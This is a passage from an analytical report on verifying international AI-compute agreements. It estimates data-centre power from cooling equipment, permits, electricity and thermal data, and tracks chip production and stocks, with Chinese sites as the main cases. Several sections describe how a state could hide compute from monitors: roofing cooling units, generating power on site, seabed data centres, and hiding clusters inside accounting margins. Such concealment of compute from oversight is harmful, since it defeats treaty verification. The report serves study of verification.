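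144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 212 MW

The two results differ by less than 1 per cent, but the match is misleading. NDEE's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), a draft from Nebraska's environmental regulator, attributes that flow to 14 towers in two buildings. Seven towers would account for 72,240 gallons a minute, or about 106 MW.

The caption probably describes one building while the calculation covered both. The alternative is that the model overestimated by a factor of two. Spread over 14 towers, the model's result comes to 7.5 MW per fan, close to the 7.6 MW implied by the permitted flow per fan. The backup generator capacity also supports this explanation. At full load, the 81 main engines in the permit burn fuel at a rate of about 590 MW. If they convert 40 per cent of that into electricity, they can supply around 235 MW. That would be a sensible reserve if the two buildings have 210 MW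 of cooling between them, but far too little if they have 210 MW each.

Epoch AI's page on the site, *Google Omaha*, puts each building at 79 MW of IT power. This also fits the lower figure, but it is weaker evidence because the page uses the same permit. Dividing 106 by 79 gives an overhead of about 1.3, which is rather high for Google, perhaps because some of the towers are spares.

So the model probably passed its test. It is still a little worrying that an error of a factor of two could go unnoticed in the caption of a showcase example, and that nobody could have spotted it from the image alone.

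### How far off the estimates are

Cooling equipment can run at different speeds and temperatures, so its real capacity may be as much as twice or half what the model predicts. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. Where it had another estimate, for example from a known number of chips, the model's results were between 77 and 118 per cent of that value. A further analysis suggests that 80 per cent of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. If the estimate is 100 MW, the true value would then have a four in five chance of being between about 70 and 140 MW.

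These figures may overstate the method's accuracy. Epoch AI adjusted the model to fit the reference data after the first comparisons showed larger errors, so the range of 77 to 118 per cent partly measures how well the adjustment worked. The institute's database also consists mostly of American sites. Errors might be larger in a country with different equipment until analysts became familiar with it.

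The worst mistakes come from misidentifying equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, which led their model to estimate 1.5 GW for a single building. They rejected the figure as unrealistic for a building of that size and later learned what the units were. They might well have missed a similar mistake that only doubled the estimate for a smaller building.

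The method does not work at all on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. One such building might exceed the threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents in the example agreement. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

Analysts can also be wrong about when a building starts operating. In Abilene, Texas, where the cloud company Oracle supplies computing power to OpenAI, Epoch AI had six sources for the power of each building. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and the institute settled on 147 MW. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a correction to its estimate of the capacity in operation there. Although the buildings were under regular observation, the institute had expected 600 MW to be running by 1 April 2026, three times the 200 MW that a post by Oracle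 implied was running on 22 April.

Idle time and maintenance also keep data centres from using their full capacity. Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, and a photograph of cooling units can't show whether a particular site is above or below that range.

On this evidence, Heim and Pilz were too pessimistic about estimating power, at least when the aim is to find how much a large site with visible cooling could draw. They were right to be pessimistic about the chips. Epoch AI estimates their type and number, but it infers the type from sales and ownership records and uses the images only to measure the space that the chips have to fill.

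### The same megawatts, different compute

A comparison between Omaha and Huawei's campus at Horinger shows how much the type of chip matters. Cottier and Bye estimated from the cooling equipment that the four AI buildings at Horinger have 286 MW of IT power capacity. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch AI checked this estimate against the site's substation (304 MW) and backup generators (230 MW).

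To estimate how much of that capacity is in use, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* multiplies it by 76 per cent, the reported share of occupied racks in the surrounding development zone, which gives about 216 MW. One of the four buildings had not yet opened, so the current figure is 170 MW. From Huawei's sales, Cottier and Bye inferred that the three working buildings held about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Huawei's disclosures put a 910C at about 0.76 of an H100, compared with about 2.5 for Nvidia's B200 and B300. Together, the Huawei chips are equivalent to 81,000 H100s.

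Google's Omaha site has 237 MW and an estimated 199,000 H100-equivalents, which is almost 1.8 times as much computing per megawatt. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes another campus in Inner Mongolia that is closer to Omaha in power, with 221 MW and 123,000 H100-equivalents. Hardware efficiency explains part of the difference. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, found that a comparable Nvidia system performs 2.6 times as many operations per watt as Huawei's system for linking 384 of its chips.

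The age of the chips matters even more than their nationality. Google's buildings in Omaha each have 79 MW, but each new one holds newer chips:

| Site or building | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omaha, building 1 (2024) | 79 | 40,000 | 510 |
| Omaha, building 3 (2026) | 79 | 111,000 | 1,400 |
| Omaha, building 5 (projected, 2028) | 79 | 401,000 | 5,100 |
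| Omaha, whole site (2026) | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |
| Bayin Ulanqab (2026) | 221 | 123,000 | 560 |
| Horinger (2026) | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |
| Horinger, building 6 (projected, 2028) | 135 | 37,000 | 270 |

If the projections are right, the fifth building in Omaha will have ten times the computing power of the first while using the same amount of electricity. An operator could presumably also put new chips in an old building without changing the outside, as long as the building's total electricity use stayed the same.

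A cluster at the example agreement's threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 21 MW at Horinger's current ratio and 12 MW at Omaha's. With the chips projected for Omaha's fifth building, it would need 2 MW. The Federation of American Scientists developed its visual guide for sites of at least 50 to 100 MW and warns that smaller ones may occupy existing buildings without the usual visible signs. If the threshold stayed at 10,000, it would therefore apply to less and less conspicuous buildings as chips improved. Better algorithms would also push the threshold down, so the buildings would be even less conspicuous.

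It is easier to tell whether a large site exceeds the threshold. Cottier and Bye give a very wide 90 per cent interval for Horinger, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. But even the lower end is more than three times the threshold, so a rival could say with some confidence that China had to declare the site. Comparisons between sites of very different sizes are also fairly reliable. Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times Horinger's estimated capacity, and would still have about eight times as much if Horinger were at the top of its range. A treaty that capped a site at, say, 100,000 H100-equivalents would be much harder to enforce with these estimates, because Horinger could be above or below the cap.

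### What a secretive state would not publish

Much of the precision in these estimates comes from documents. American data centres need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and local governments usually put the applications online. The Omaha permit lists every engine and the water flow through each tower. In July 2026 a public notice from the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment, *Westwood Solutions LLC*, invited comments on another 24 cooling towers and 76 main generators at the same address. At seven towers to a building, the new towers would serve three more buildings. A satellite would not have recorded any of this equipment until workers began to install it.

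The permits have gaps even in the United States. The Omaha papers are in the name of Westwood Solutions LLC, so anyone searching for Google would miss them. Companies also change their plans after filing them. Some of the largest AI data centres have far less backup capacity than they need at full load, so counting generators can be misleading.

Company statements and experts fill other gaps. Builders have disclosed the number of chips at a site, and Elon Musk has posted about xAI's chip numbers. Epoch AI removed several buildings from its estimate for Meta's Prometheus site because an industry expert said they did not hold the new chips. Photographs cannot show who uses a data centre, which is often secret because AI companies rent much of their capacity.

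Part of the method still works without such documents. For Bayin Ulanqab, Epoch AI lists satellite images, the cooling model and data on chips as the basis of its estimate, but no permits or company disclosures. It can say only that the chips may belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The Horinger estimate relies more on Chinese sources. Huawei's documents suggested that the campus was meant for large AI models, a local government announced that one building had passed its completion checks, and a report on the wider zone gave the occupancy rate of 76 per cent. Without the occupancy rate, the estimate for the four buildings would have been about a third higher. Such figures are provisional. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* reports that the institute lowered its estimate for Horinger from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents on 6 November 2026.

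Besides withholding documents, a government that wanted to mislead could put its cooling equipment under a roof, or install units it did not need to hide a later expansion. SALT II dealt with a similar problem by banning shelters over missile silos, and an AI treaty could require the parties to leave cooling equipment in view. Amazon's buildings would make that rule hard to write, because the company presumably chose their design for ordinary commercial reasons, and the 1972 agreements exempted existing construction practices from the ban on concealment.

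## What electricity and heat reveal

Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, but they still need electricity and have to get rid of heat. A power plant or grid connection supplies the site, the chips turn nearly all the electricity into heat, and the cooling system releases that heat into the air or water. Outsiders can try to measure this flow of energy at several points.

### How much power, and who can measure it

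Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 MW. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives about 130 MW for 100,000. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, calculate that 100,000 would draw 70 MW for the chips alone and about 150 MW with the rest of the servers and the network. The estimates are closer than they appear, because the 10 MW figure is rounded and the Nvidia data sheet behind it implies nearly 13 MW.

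Cooling and other overheads typically add about 30 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, so a site with 100,000 H100s would need roughly 170 to 195 MW. The largest AI site, Colossus 2, has about ten times as much, with 1.8 GW of active power according to *New Look, New Tools*, a newsletter from Cleanview, which tracks energy projects.

Newer chips need less power for the same amount of computing, as at Google's Omaha site. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) lists 509,000 H100-equivalents at 421 MW of IT power, or 83 MW per 100,000 H100-equivalents. *Mechanisms to Verify* uses an estimate that the number of operations chips perform per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year.

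What an outsider can measure depends on how close they can get:

| Point in the flow | What an outsider could measure | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Size of the substation, warmth of its transformers | Satellite |
| Grid connection | Consumption hour by hour | Utility records |
| Generators on site | Number of turbines and stacks, heat of the exhaust | Satellite |
| Chips | Power use of each rack | Entry to the building |
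| Cooling system | Number of units, and which ones are warm | Satellite, or airspace for finer detail |
| Surroundings | Warmer air downwind, noise and vibration | Sensors on the ground nearby |

Hourly electricity consumption is the best measurement, but it is also the one a rival is least likely to get openly, because a utility would have to cooperate or spies would have to steal its records. Under a treaty with inspectors, the same readings could support what *Mechanisms to Verify* calls power accounting. Inspectors would calculate how much power the declared chips should draw and compare that with the meter readings. Higher readings than expected would suggest undeclared chips. The comparison becomes difficult when a building mixes old chips with new ones, or AI chips with ordinary servers.

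### A flat load and its look-alikes

A data centre's electricity demand stays high and nearly flat day and night, because its chips are too expensive to leave idle and many of their jobs run around the clock. An office block uses much more electricity by day than at night, so an analyst with hourly readings could rule out most commercial buildings.

Several industries have the same profile. An aluminium smelter passes current through molten material that would solidify if the power stayed off for long. A chip plant has to keep its machines running and its clean-room air circulating overnight. A cryptocurrency mine, a warehouse of computers that earn digital coins, loses income whenever it stops. Koopmanschap and Barten add paper mills, chemical plants, cold stores, telephone exchanges and large hospital or university campuses.

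Cryptocurrency mines are probably the hardest sites to tell apart from AI data centres. The US Energy Information Administration, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, identified 137 in the United States with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW. They average 75 MW, enough for roughly 60,000 to 75,000 H100s, and the largest reach 500 MW. An analyst can usually recognise a smelter from its long furnace halls and deliveries of raw material. A mine is a data centre with different chips, so its transformers, cooling and electrical load resemble those of an AI data centre. If an owner replaced the mining machines with AI chips, electricity records and photographs might not show the change.

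The smaller an electrical load is, the more other sites have a similar one. Koopmanschap and Barten use Pilz and Heim's estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, which is probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A cluster of 100 H100s draws about 0.1 MW. The United States alone has millions of business customers of about that size, so searching their bills for a small AI cluster would be close to hopeless.

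Electricity records are more useful for checking a building that analysts already have reason to suspect. A plain warehouse that draws 10 MW at three in the morning deserves a closer look, even if it has no visible cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten note more generally that visual detection and power monitoring are independent, so a site that escapes one may still show up in the other.

The records could also confirm that a site is not running, as long as the monitor knows about any generators. A data centre that draws almost no power cannot be training a large model, whatever chips it contains. *Mechanisms to Verify* suggests using power draw, and possibly thermal images, to check that an operator has shut a data centre down. This check avoids the problem of look-alikes, because the monitor already knows that the building is a data centre.

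### Power plants on the site

A data centre with its own power plant may leave no record with a utility. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a relatively easy way to defeat power monitoring, and American developers are already generating their own power for commercial reasons. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* describes a mix of grid power and on-site gas at Abilene, and a planned 2 GW campus in nearby Shackelford County that will run on its own gas network. Cleanview reports that Meta has put computers in tents powered by off-grid gas turbines at its Prometheus site in Ohio. As such arrangements become common, the lack of a large grid connection will be weaker evidence that a site is not a data centre.

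But a power plant is hard to overlook. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the gas turbines at Colossus can be seen from above standing in rows and facing the same way, with circular exhaust stacks beside square air filters.

Generating power on the site also more than doubles the heat released there. A gas turbine or diesel engine turns perhaps 40 per cent of its fuel's energy into electricity, so supplying 130 MW means burning fuel at a rate of about 325 MW. The chips give off the 130 MW as heat, and most of the other 195 MW leaves through the exhaust. Diesel engines would burn about 780,000 litres a day at that rate, enough to fill 26 road tankers carrying 30,000 litres each. Even a 13 MW site would need two or three tankers a day. Piping in gas underground avoids this traffic, but it requires people to lay the pipe and a supplier to sell the gas.

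Nuclear power would need few fuel deliveries. *Mechanisms to Verify* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, and concludes that a state might be able to produce substantial power covertly. But satellites might detect the heat. At the usual efficiency of about a third, a reactor supplying 130 MW of electricity produces nearly 400 MW of heat, and the National Academies thought infrared satellites could detect a plutonium reactor releasing around 250 MW.

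In the United States, a large power plant also leaves a trail of documents. Cleanview found Amazon's plan for a 7.65 GW gas power plant in West Texas for a data centre campus, and Amazon then confirmed it. Cleanview linked the project to Amazon in a few hours, using a database that had taken two and a half years to build.

### What thermal satellites can resolve

A thermal camera in orbit can measure the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off, by day or night. It measures only the outside of a roof or cooling unit, so headlines about satellites that look inside buildings are misleading. Thick cloud also blocks the view. The London company SatVu, which operates the sharpest commercial thermal satellite, advertises monitoring "regardless of weather" in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), but that cannot be literally true of an infrared camera.

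The American Landsat programme is the usual free source of surface temperature data. According to *HeatMat* (2026), a study of heat in cities, it records temperatures at 100 metres per pixel every 16 days. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres. That is a fifth of the area one Landsat pixel covers, so the satellite would blend the building's temperature with that of the car park and fields around it.

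SatVu's HotSat-2 has a resolution of 3.5 metres, so the same building covers about 160 pixels. Its chief executive, Anthony Baker, said in The National's *Heat-tracking satellite can see inside conflict zone buildings* (2026) that his satellites can pick out a vehicle, while Landsat can pick out a building. A large cooling fan would still be less than two pixels wide, so analysts would count fans in ordinary photographs and use the thermal image to see which units were warm.

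Heat shows whether a site is running. A finished data centre looks much the same in a photograph whether it is full of working chips or empty, and the Federation of American Scientists considers optical images better for following construction than operation. Optical images do sometimes contain clues. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* cites coloured ghosting over the fans, as at Horinger, and cars parked at the entrances as evidence that two buildings are operating. Heat is more direct evidence, because transformers warm up as they carry current and cooling units give off more heat as the computers work harder.

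*Mechanisms to Verify* also suggests that a data centre's temperature may stay within a narrow range all day because its chips never stop, while an ordinary roof warms in the sun and cools at night. Testing this would take several images a day, which Landsat cannot provide. SatVu might eventually provide them, as it plans ten satellites that could return to a site up to 20 times a day, according to Payload's *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer*. SatVu's first satellite failed in 2023 after about six months, and the company is currently known to have only one working, HotSat-2, which launched on 30 March 2026.

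### Few tests on working data centres

Few published tests cover working data centres, and none resembles a proper trial, in which analysts would examine a mix of running data centres, idle ones and unrelated buildings without knowing which was which.

The best-known example is a single thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, which the company SatVu released in December 2025. SatVu says in Satellite Evolution's *SatVu releases first-of-its-kind thermal image revealing true operational activity* (2025) that rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards show up as distinct warm areas, making clear which parts of the site were active and which were dormant. The company called the view "near-real-time", but according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, its first satellite probably took the image in 2023, before the satellite failed.

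The image makes it plausible that thermal satellites can tell an active hall from an idle one at a very large site. SatVu did not name the mine or publish operating records that others could use to check its reading. Rockdale's best-known mine uses about 700 MW, more than fifty times the demand of 10,000 H100s, so the image reveals little about how a smaller site would look. It is also a slightly awkward example of data-centre monitoring because it shows a bitcoin mine, which a treaty monitor would have to tell apart from a data centre.

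SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) shows HotSat-2's first pictures, of two oil refineries and a gas plant. The satellite photographed one of the refineries, in Cuba, on 25 April, two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude. This is promising for industrial monitoring in general. SynMax, another monitoring company, used thermal images from a drone to check whether the Abilene data centre was operating. A foreign government would need access to the airspace to do the same.

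Researchers have also looked for heat from data centres in free satellite data, mostly because neighbours worry about it. Their results conflict. Fortune (2026) reported that a Cambridge-led team analysed NASA surface temperatures around more than 6,000 data centres and found an average rise of about 2 °C between 2004 and 2024, with effects reaching about 10 kilometres. If this were right, even coarse satellite data might help locate a data centre.

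The Uptime Institute (2026), which advises the data centre industry, objects that the sites power up gradually and do not produce enough heat to cause such abrupt rises. A rough calculation supports the objection. Heat of 100 MW spread evenly over a circle 10 kilometres in radius comes to about 0.3 watts per square metre, and sunlight averages several hundred times that. Clearing and paving land could easily have a larger effect than the computers.

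A later study used Landsat images of twelve data centres near Tokyo. The only detailed report of it is Head Topics' *New Study Debunks Data Center Heat Island Theory Amid AI Expansion Debate*, which is openly hostile to opponents of data centres, so the results call for some caution. At the site with the clearest before-and-after record, the surface became about 2 °C cooler than comparison areas after development, and the main building showed no significant warming late at night. A pale new roof might explain the cooling. This matters to a treaty monitor because Landsat apparently did not detect a working data centre even though the researchers already knew where it was and when it opened.

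A data centre's heat can be measured near the ground. Researchers from Arizona State University drove temperature sensors around four data centres of 36 to 169 MW near Phoenix. The air downwind was on average 0.7 to 0.9 °C warmer than the air upwind, according to Pulse 2.0's *Data Centers Can Raise Nearby Temperatures By Up To 4 Degrees*. But a monitor who could get that close would usually have better ways of investigating the building.

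On this evidence, high-resolution thermal images can probably show whether a known large site has started up. Nobody has shown publicly that they can find an unknown one, or measure its power accurately enough to estimate how many chips it holds.

### A test case under the sea

In a September 2026 study, Teague and colleagues calculated how well several sensors would work on a data centre on the seabed. They did not run a field trial, but the study is unusually explicit about what each sensor could detect. Real underwater data centres are small. Microsoft's largest, which ran off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, drew 240 kW. The study's hypothetical data centre has 100,000 H100-equivalents drawing 150 to 200 MW in 75 to 100 steel pods, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares at a depth of about 35 metres.

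Seawater carries the heat away, and the question for a thermal satellite is how much the surface warms. The estimate works like this:

temperature rise = heat released ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of the cluster × depth of mixing)

A cluster 100 metres wide that releases 200 MW of heat into a current of 0.17 metres per second would warm the water by 0.3 °C, if the heat mixes through a depth of 10 metres. Sea surface temperature varies naturally by 0.3 to 0.5 °C even in calmer ocean basins, and coastal currents are usually faster than 0.17 metres per second, which would make the rise smaller. In nearly still water, such as a lake, 150 MW released across 300 metres would warm the surface by about 0.7 °C, or 2.4 °C in summer, when only the upper layer mixes. Teague and colleagues conclude that thermal detection is unlikely except in shallow or calm water.

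This may be a little too pessimistic. The data centre stays in one place, and natural variation partly averages out over many images of the same spot, so a small but permanent warm patch could eventually become noticeable. Researchers have used satellites to track the warm-water plume from a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometres, although the plant was about thirty times as powerful as the imagined data centre and released its water at the surface. SatVu's images of North Korea's Yongbyon complex also showed more activity as river water cooled the reactors, according to The National.

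Sound travels further. Transformers hum at twice the frequency of the electricity supply, 100 or 120 Hz, and Teague and colleagues estimate that the cluster's combined hum would be somewhat quieter than an offshore wind turbine. Their simplest formula gives a detection range of 3 to 60 kilometres for an underwater microphone. They narrow this to roughly 5 to 20 kilometres because shallow water absorbs and scatters more sound than the formula allows for. A coastal state's territorial sea extends 22 kilometres, so a foreign navy would probably have to place its microphones within those waters.

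Even then, a hum at 100 Hz would prove very little, because ships, oil platforms, wind farms and pumping stations make similar sounds. An analyst would have to show that the source never moved and that nobody had declared an installation there. Confirming that it was a data centre would probably take an underwater drone with sonar, which an alert host could detect. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly consider vibration and noise sensors on land useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a country.

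Optical and radar satellites cannot detect the pods once they are on the seabed, but they can watch the ships and shipyards. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables such a site would need. These ships broadcast their positions by transponder, and radar satellites can help identify a ship whose transponder is off. Perhaps 20 to 30 shipyards could build the pods. Teague and colleagues therefore expect construction to be much easier to detect than operation, unless the work was finished before monitoring began or looked like ordinary commercial activity.

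Repairs would bring ships back to the site. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Technicians fix many such faults by hand, for instance by reseating a network connector. The Orkney pod needed no visits in two years, and its servers failed at an eighth of the usual rate, but it had no AI chips and lacked the dense network that a large training run needs.

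## Counting chips from factory to owner

If outsiders knew how many AI chips had been made and where most of them had gone, they could work out how many might be in undeclared data centres. Few companies can make these chips and most of them publish accounts, so analysts can estimate production fairly well, but tracking the chips after they are sold is much harder.

### Five stages of production

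1. **Lithography.** Machines use light to print circuit patterns on discs of silicon called wafers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Equipment makers that are listed on a stock exchange report their sales, sometimes by country.
2. **Logic.** A chip factory, or fab, uses these and many other machines to make logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced ones, and SMIC is the leading Chinese producer. A fab is a large, permanent building with a steady demand for power, and TSMC publishes its revenue for each generation of technology.
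3. **Memory.** Stacks of memory dies, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), supply the logic with data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate production, while CXMT and the smaller XMC are starting up in China. Analysts rely on the suppliers' disclosures and market shares.
4. **Packaging.** This step joins logic and memory into a finished chip. TSMC dominates it too, and the industry press reports its capacity in wafers a month.
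5. **Servers.** Companies such as Supermicro and Dell build the chips into servers and sell them. The servers cross borders, so they appear in customs records.

Koopmanschap and Barten think this concentration makes it feasible to monitor production, and even to halt it, under a treaty that tracks chips from the fab onwards. Without such a treaty, outsiders depend on what companies publish, which varies. Besi, which makes machines for bonding dies together, reports its Chinese revenue every quarter, and China's share of its sales rose from about 27 per cent in early 2025 to 45 per cent by the end of the year. EV Group, which makes a related machine that Huawei's plans depend on even more, is private and publishes no accounts.

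Epoch AI uses such records to check its production figures. It estimates the supply of logic wafers from TSMC's revenue, packaging from reported capacity, and memory from suppliers' disclosures, then calculates the share of each that the known AI chips would have used. If the chips needed more memory than the industry had made, at least one estimate would be wrong.

### From machines to finished chips

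An analyst who knows what equipment a fab has can estimate its output in stages:

wafers = machines × exposures per machine ÷ exposures per wafer

chips allowed by logic = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip × packaging yield

chips allowed by memory = memory supply ÷ memory per chip × packaging yield

The lower of the last two figures limits production. Export controls keep SMIC from buying EUV machines, so it has to expose some layers several times with older ones, and each machine processes fewer wafers.

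Yield, the share of dies that work, is probably the hardest of these quantities to observe. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cite yields below 50 per cent at SMIC and around 90 per cent at TSMC for the same generation of technology. Larger dies also have lower yields, because they are more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, the density of defects that gives a 137-square-millimetre phone chip a yield of 70 per cent would give an 800-square-millimetre die a yield of only 12 per cent.

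Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. At the defect density in that example, the smaller design would raise the yield from 18 to 35 per cent. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so the fab would get over three times as many working dies from the same number of wafers, without any change to the building.

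### How many Ascend chips does Huawei make?

Huawei discloses little about its production, and estimates differ widely. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman estimated that it made 200,000 chips in 2024 and reported a target of 400,000 for 2025. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 in 2025.

For 2026 its median estimate is 1.5 million, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's output is about 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's share of the two companies' compute is therefore small on any reading, and even at the extremes of the confidence intervals its output is only 6 per cent of Nvidia's. A treaty monitor would care more about the absolute number, which Epoch AI built up from the memory available for each type of chip:

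| Source of memory | Chip | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary memory, probably Chinese | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled foreign HBM | Ascend 910C | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 |
| Newly smuggled HBM | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 |

The second row shows how such an estimate works:

1. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, each holding 16 gigabytes, before American export controls took effect. Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent went to Huawei, or 166 million gigabytes.
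2. By the end of 2025 Huawei had made about 300,000 of the older 910B chips, with 64 gigabytes each, and 610,000 of the 910C, with 128. If a fifth of the chips failed in packaging, they used up 122 million gigabytes.
3. The remaining 45 million gigabytes would be enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs.
4. Memory smuggled in 2025 probably saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000.

If Huawei received 70 per cent of the stockpile instead of 80, the third step would give 150,000 chips instead of 280,000. The remainder is a small difference between two large numbers, so a modest error in either changes it a lot. The fourth step is even less reliable, because Epoch AI treated unusual jumps in the revenue of two memory distributors as smuggling and converted the money at $15 a gigabyte, a method it calls highly speculative.

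The total of 1.5 million matches a press report of what Huawei expects to ship. The match offers limited reassurance because the largest row in the table also comes from a press report about Huawei's plans. A government that wanted to mislead foreign analysts could arrange for both reports.

Counting wafers at Chinese fabs would have missed many of the earlier chips. A 910C that was taken apart contained logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. According to Blablová and Rahman, TSMC is thought to have made more than 2 million Ascend dies for shell companies linked to Huawei after export controls had banned this. At two dies each, that is enough for about a million 910Cs. TSMC says it complied with the rules. If TSMC did not know who the customer was, an outside analyst reading its published accounts had little chance of finding out.

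### The chip balance

Monitors could combine production with trade in one sum for each country:

unlocated chips = opening stock + production + imports − exports − retirements − chips located

Imports and exports cancel out for the world as a whole. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures for the global stock, which they give as 20.2 million chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of these to named companies. Another 1.12 million belonged to Chinese owners and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to leave around a million chips unaccounted for, and they take this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

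These figures almost certainly count H100-equivalents, not physical chips, since ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites Epoch AI's total as 20 million H100-equivalents. The difference matters to anyone searching for the hardware, because a million missing H100-equivalents could be 400,000 of Nvidia's B300s.

Tracing a chip to an owner also falls far short of locating it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not record where the chips are, and when an AI company rents computing power, the database lists the cloud company as owner. In a search limited to large sites, Epoch AI had identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of the total, about 3 million H100-equivalents. Under the strict terms of the equation, the other 17 million were unlocated. Most of them are surely in the ordinary data centres of Google, Microsoft and similar companies, but a company could put some of its chips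 in an undeclared building and they would still count as traced. The figures for Chinese owners also leave out smuggled chips, so the database must attribute those to someone else. A million is therefore not a safe upper limit.

The stock has more than doubled since the end of 2025, when it stood at 20 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia's 23 million for 2026 would be enough to more than double it on their own. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the chips Google designs with Broadcom added another 2 million in the third quarter, and that the compute sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the stock would reach roughly 50 million by the end of 2026.

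A 5 per cent error in a total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents is about a million, or ten clusters of 100,000. In a total of 50 million, it is 2.5 million, or 25 such clusters. An error of only 5 per cent would be very good, since the 90 per cent intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* mostly extend about 1.5-fold in either direction. Some of these errors cancel out when analysts add up many chip types and quarters, but a wrong assumption about prices would affect all the estimates.

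Timing adds another error. Epoch AI generally counts an Nvidia chip when Nvidia books the sale, but the buyer may be a server manufacturer, and the chip may not start running until weeks or months later. With about 30 million H100-equivalents sold in 2026, a one-month delay would leave 2.5 million of them in transit at any time. An owner could plausibly explain a missing cluster as a late delivery.

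A treaty monitor would need the balance for one country. ChinaTalk's estimate for China, from the first half of 2026, is the most complete public attempt:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
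| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is about 1.8 million without the chips rented abroad, which would not count in a balance for Chinese territory. The customs data in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* fit this reasonably well. They suggest that about 10 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in China, including what China made itself, and 72 per cent in the United States. Federal Reserve staff (2026) are more cautious, and treat verified Chinese systems as a lower bound because much of the country's computing infrastructure is opaque.

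A comment under the ChinaTalk article links to a Chinese government speech that apparently put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025. A petaFLOP is a thousand trillion operations. The total equals 1.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit precision, or 0.8 million if it refers to 8-bit.

Suppose a monitor could estimate China's stock of 1.8 million H100-equivalents to within 5 per cent, or 90,000. By the arithmetic used for plutonium stocks, China could hide about a fifth of that margin, or 18,000, with little risk that the balance would reveal it. That is nearly two clusters at the example agreement's threshold of 10,000. Based on ChinaTalk's ranges, the real margin is probably at least 500,000, so China could hide a cluster of 100,000.

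### Chips compared with plutonium

Chips are easier to count than nuclear material, and they carry serial numbers. The monitor can also tolerate larger errors. Eight kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb, is about 0.007 per cent of all the plutonium the United States ever acquired. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents is 0.5 per cent of the 20.2 million, about seventy times as large a share.

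However, most of these advantages depend on access. Satellites cannot read a chip's serial number. A chip that is switched off emits nothing, and a crate of servers looks like other freight. An emptied server rack also leaves no trace of what ran there comparable to the particles left by enriched uranium, which inspectors can find long afterwards.

Chips also become obsolete, whereas plutonium from the 1950s still works in a bomb. If the compute sold keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, chips more than two years old make up only about a sixth of the total, so mistakes about early production soon matter less. But old chips are obsolete only by comparison with newer ones. If a treaty stopped or slowed the production of new chips, old ones would stay useful for longer, and better algorithms would let a hidden stock do more each year. Errors in the opening inventory would then matter for almost as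 long as the hardware lasted.

### The leak into China

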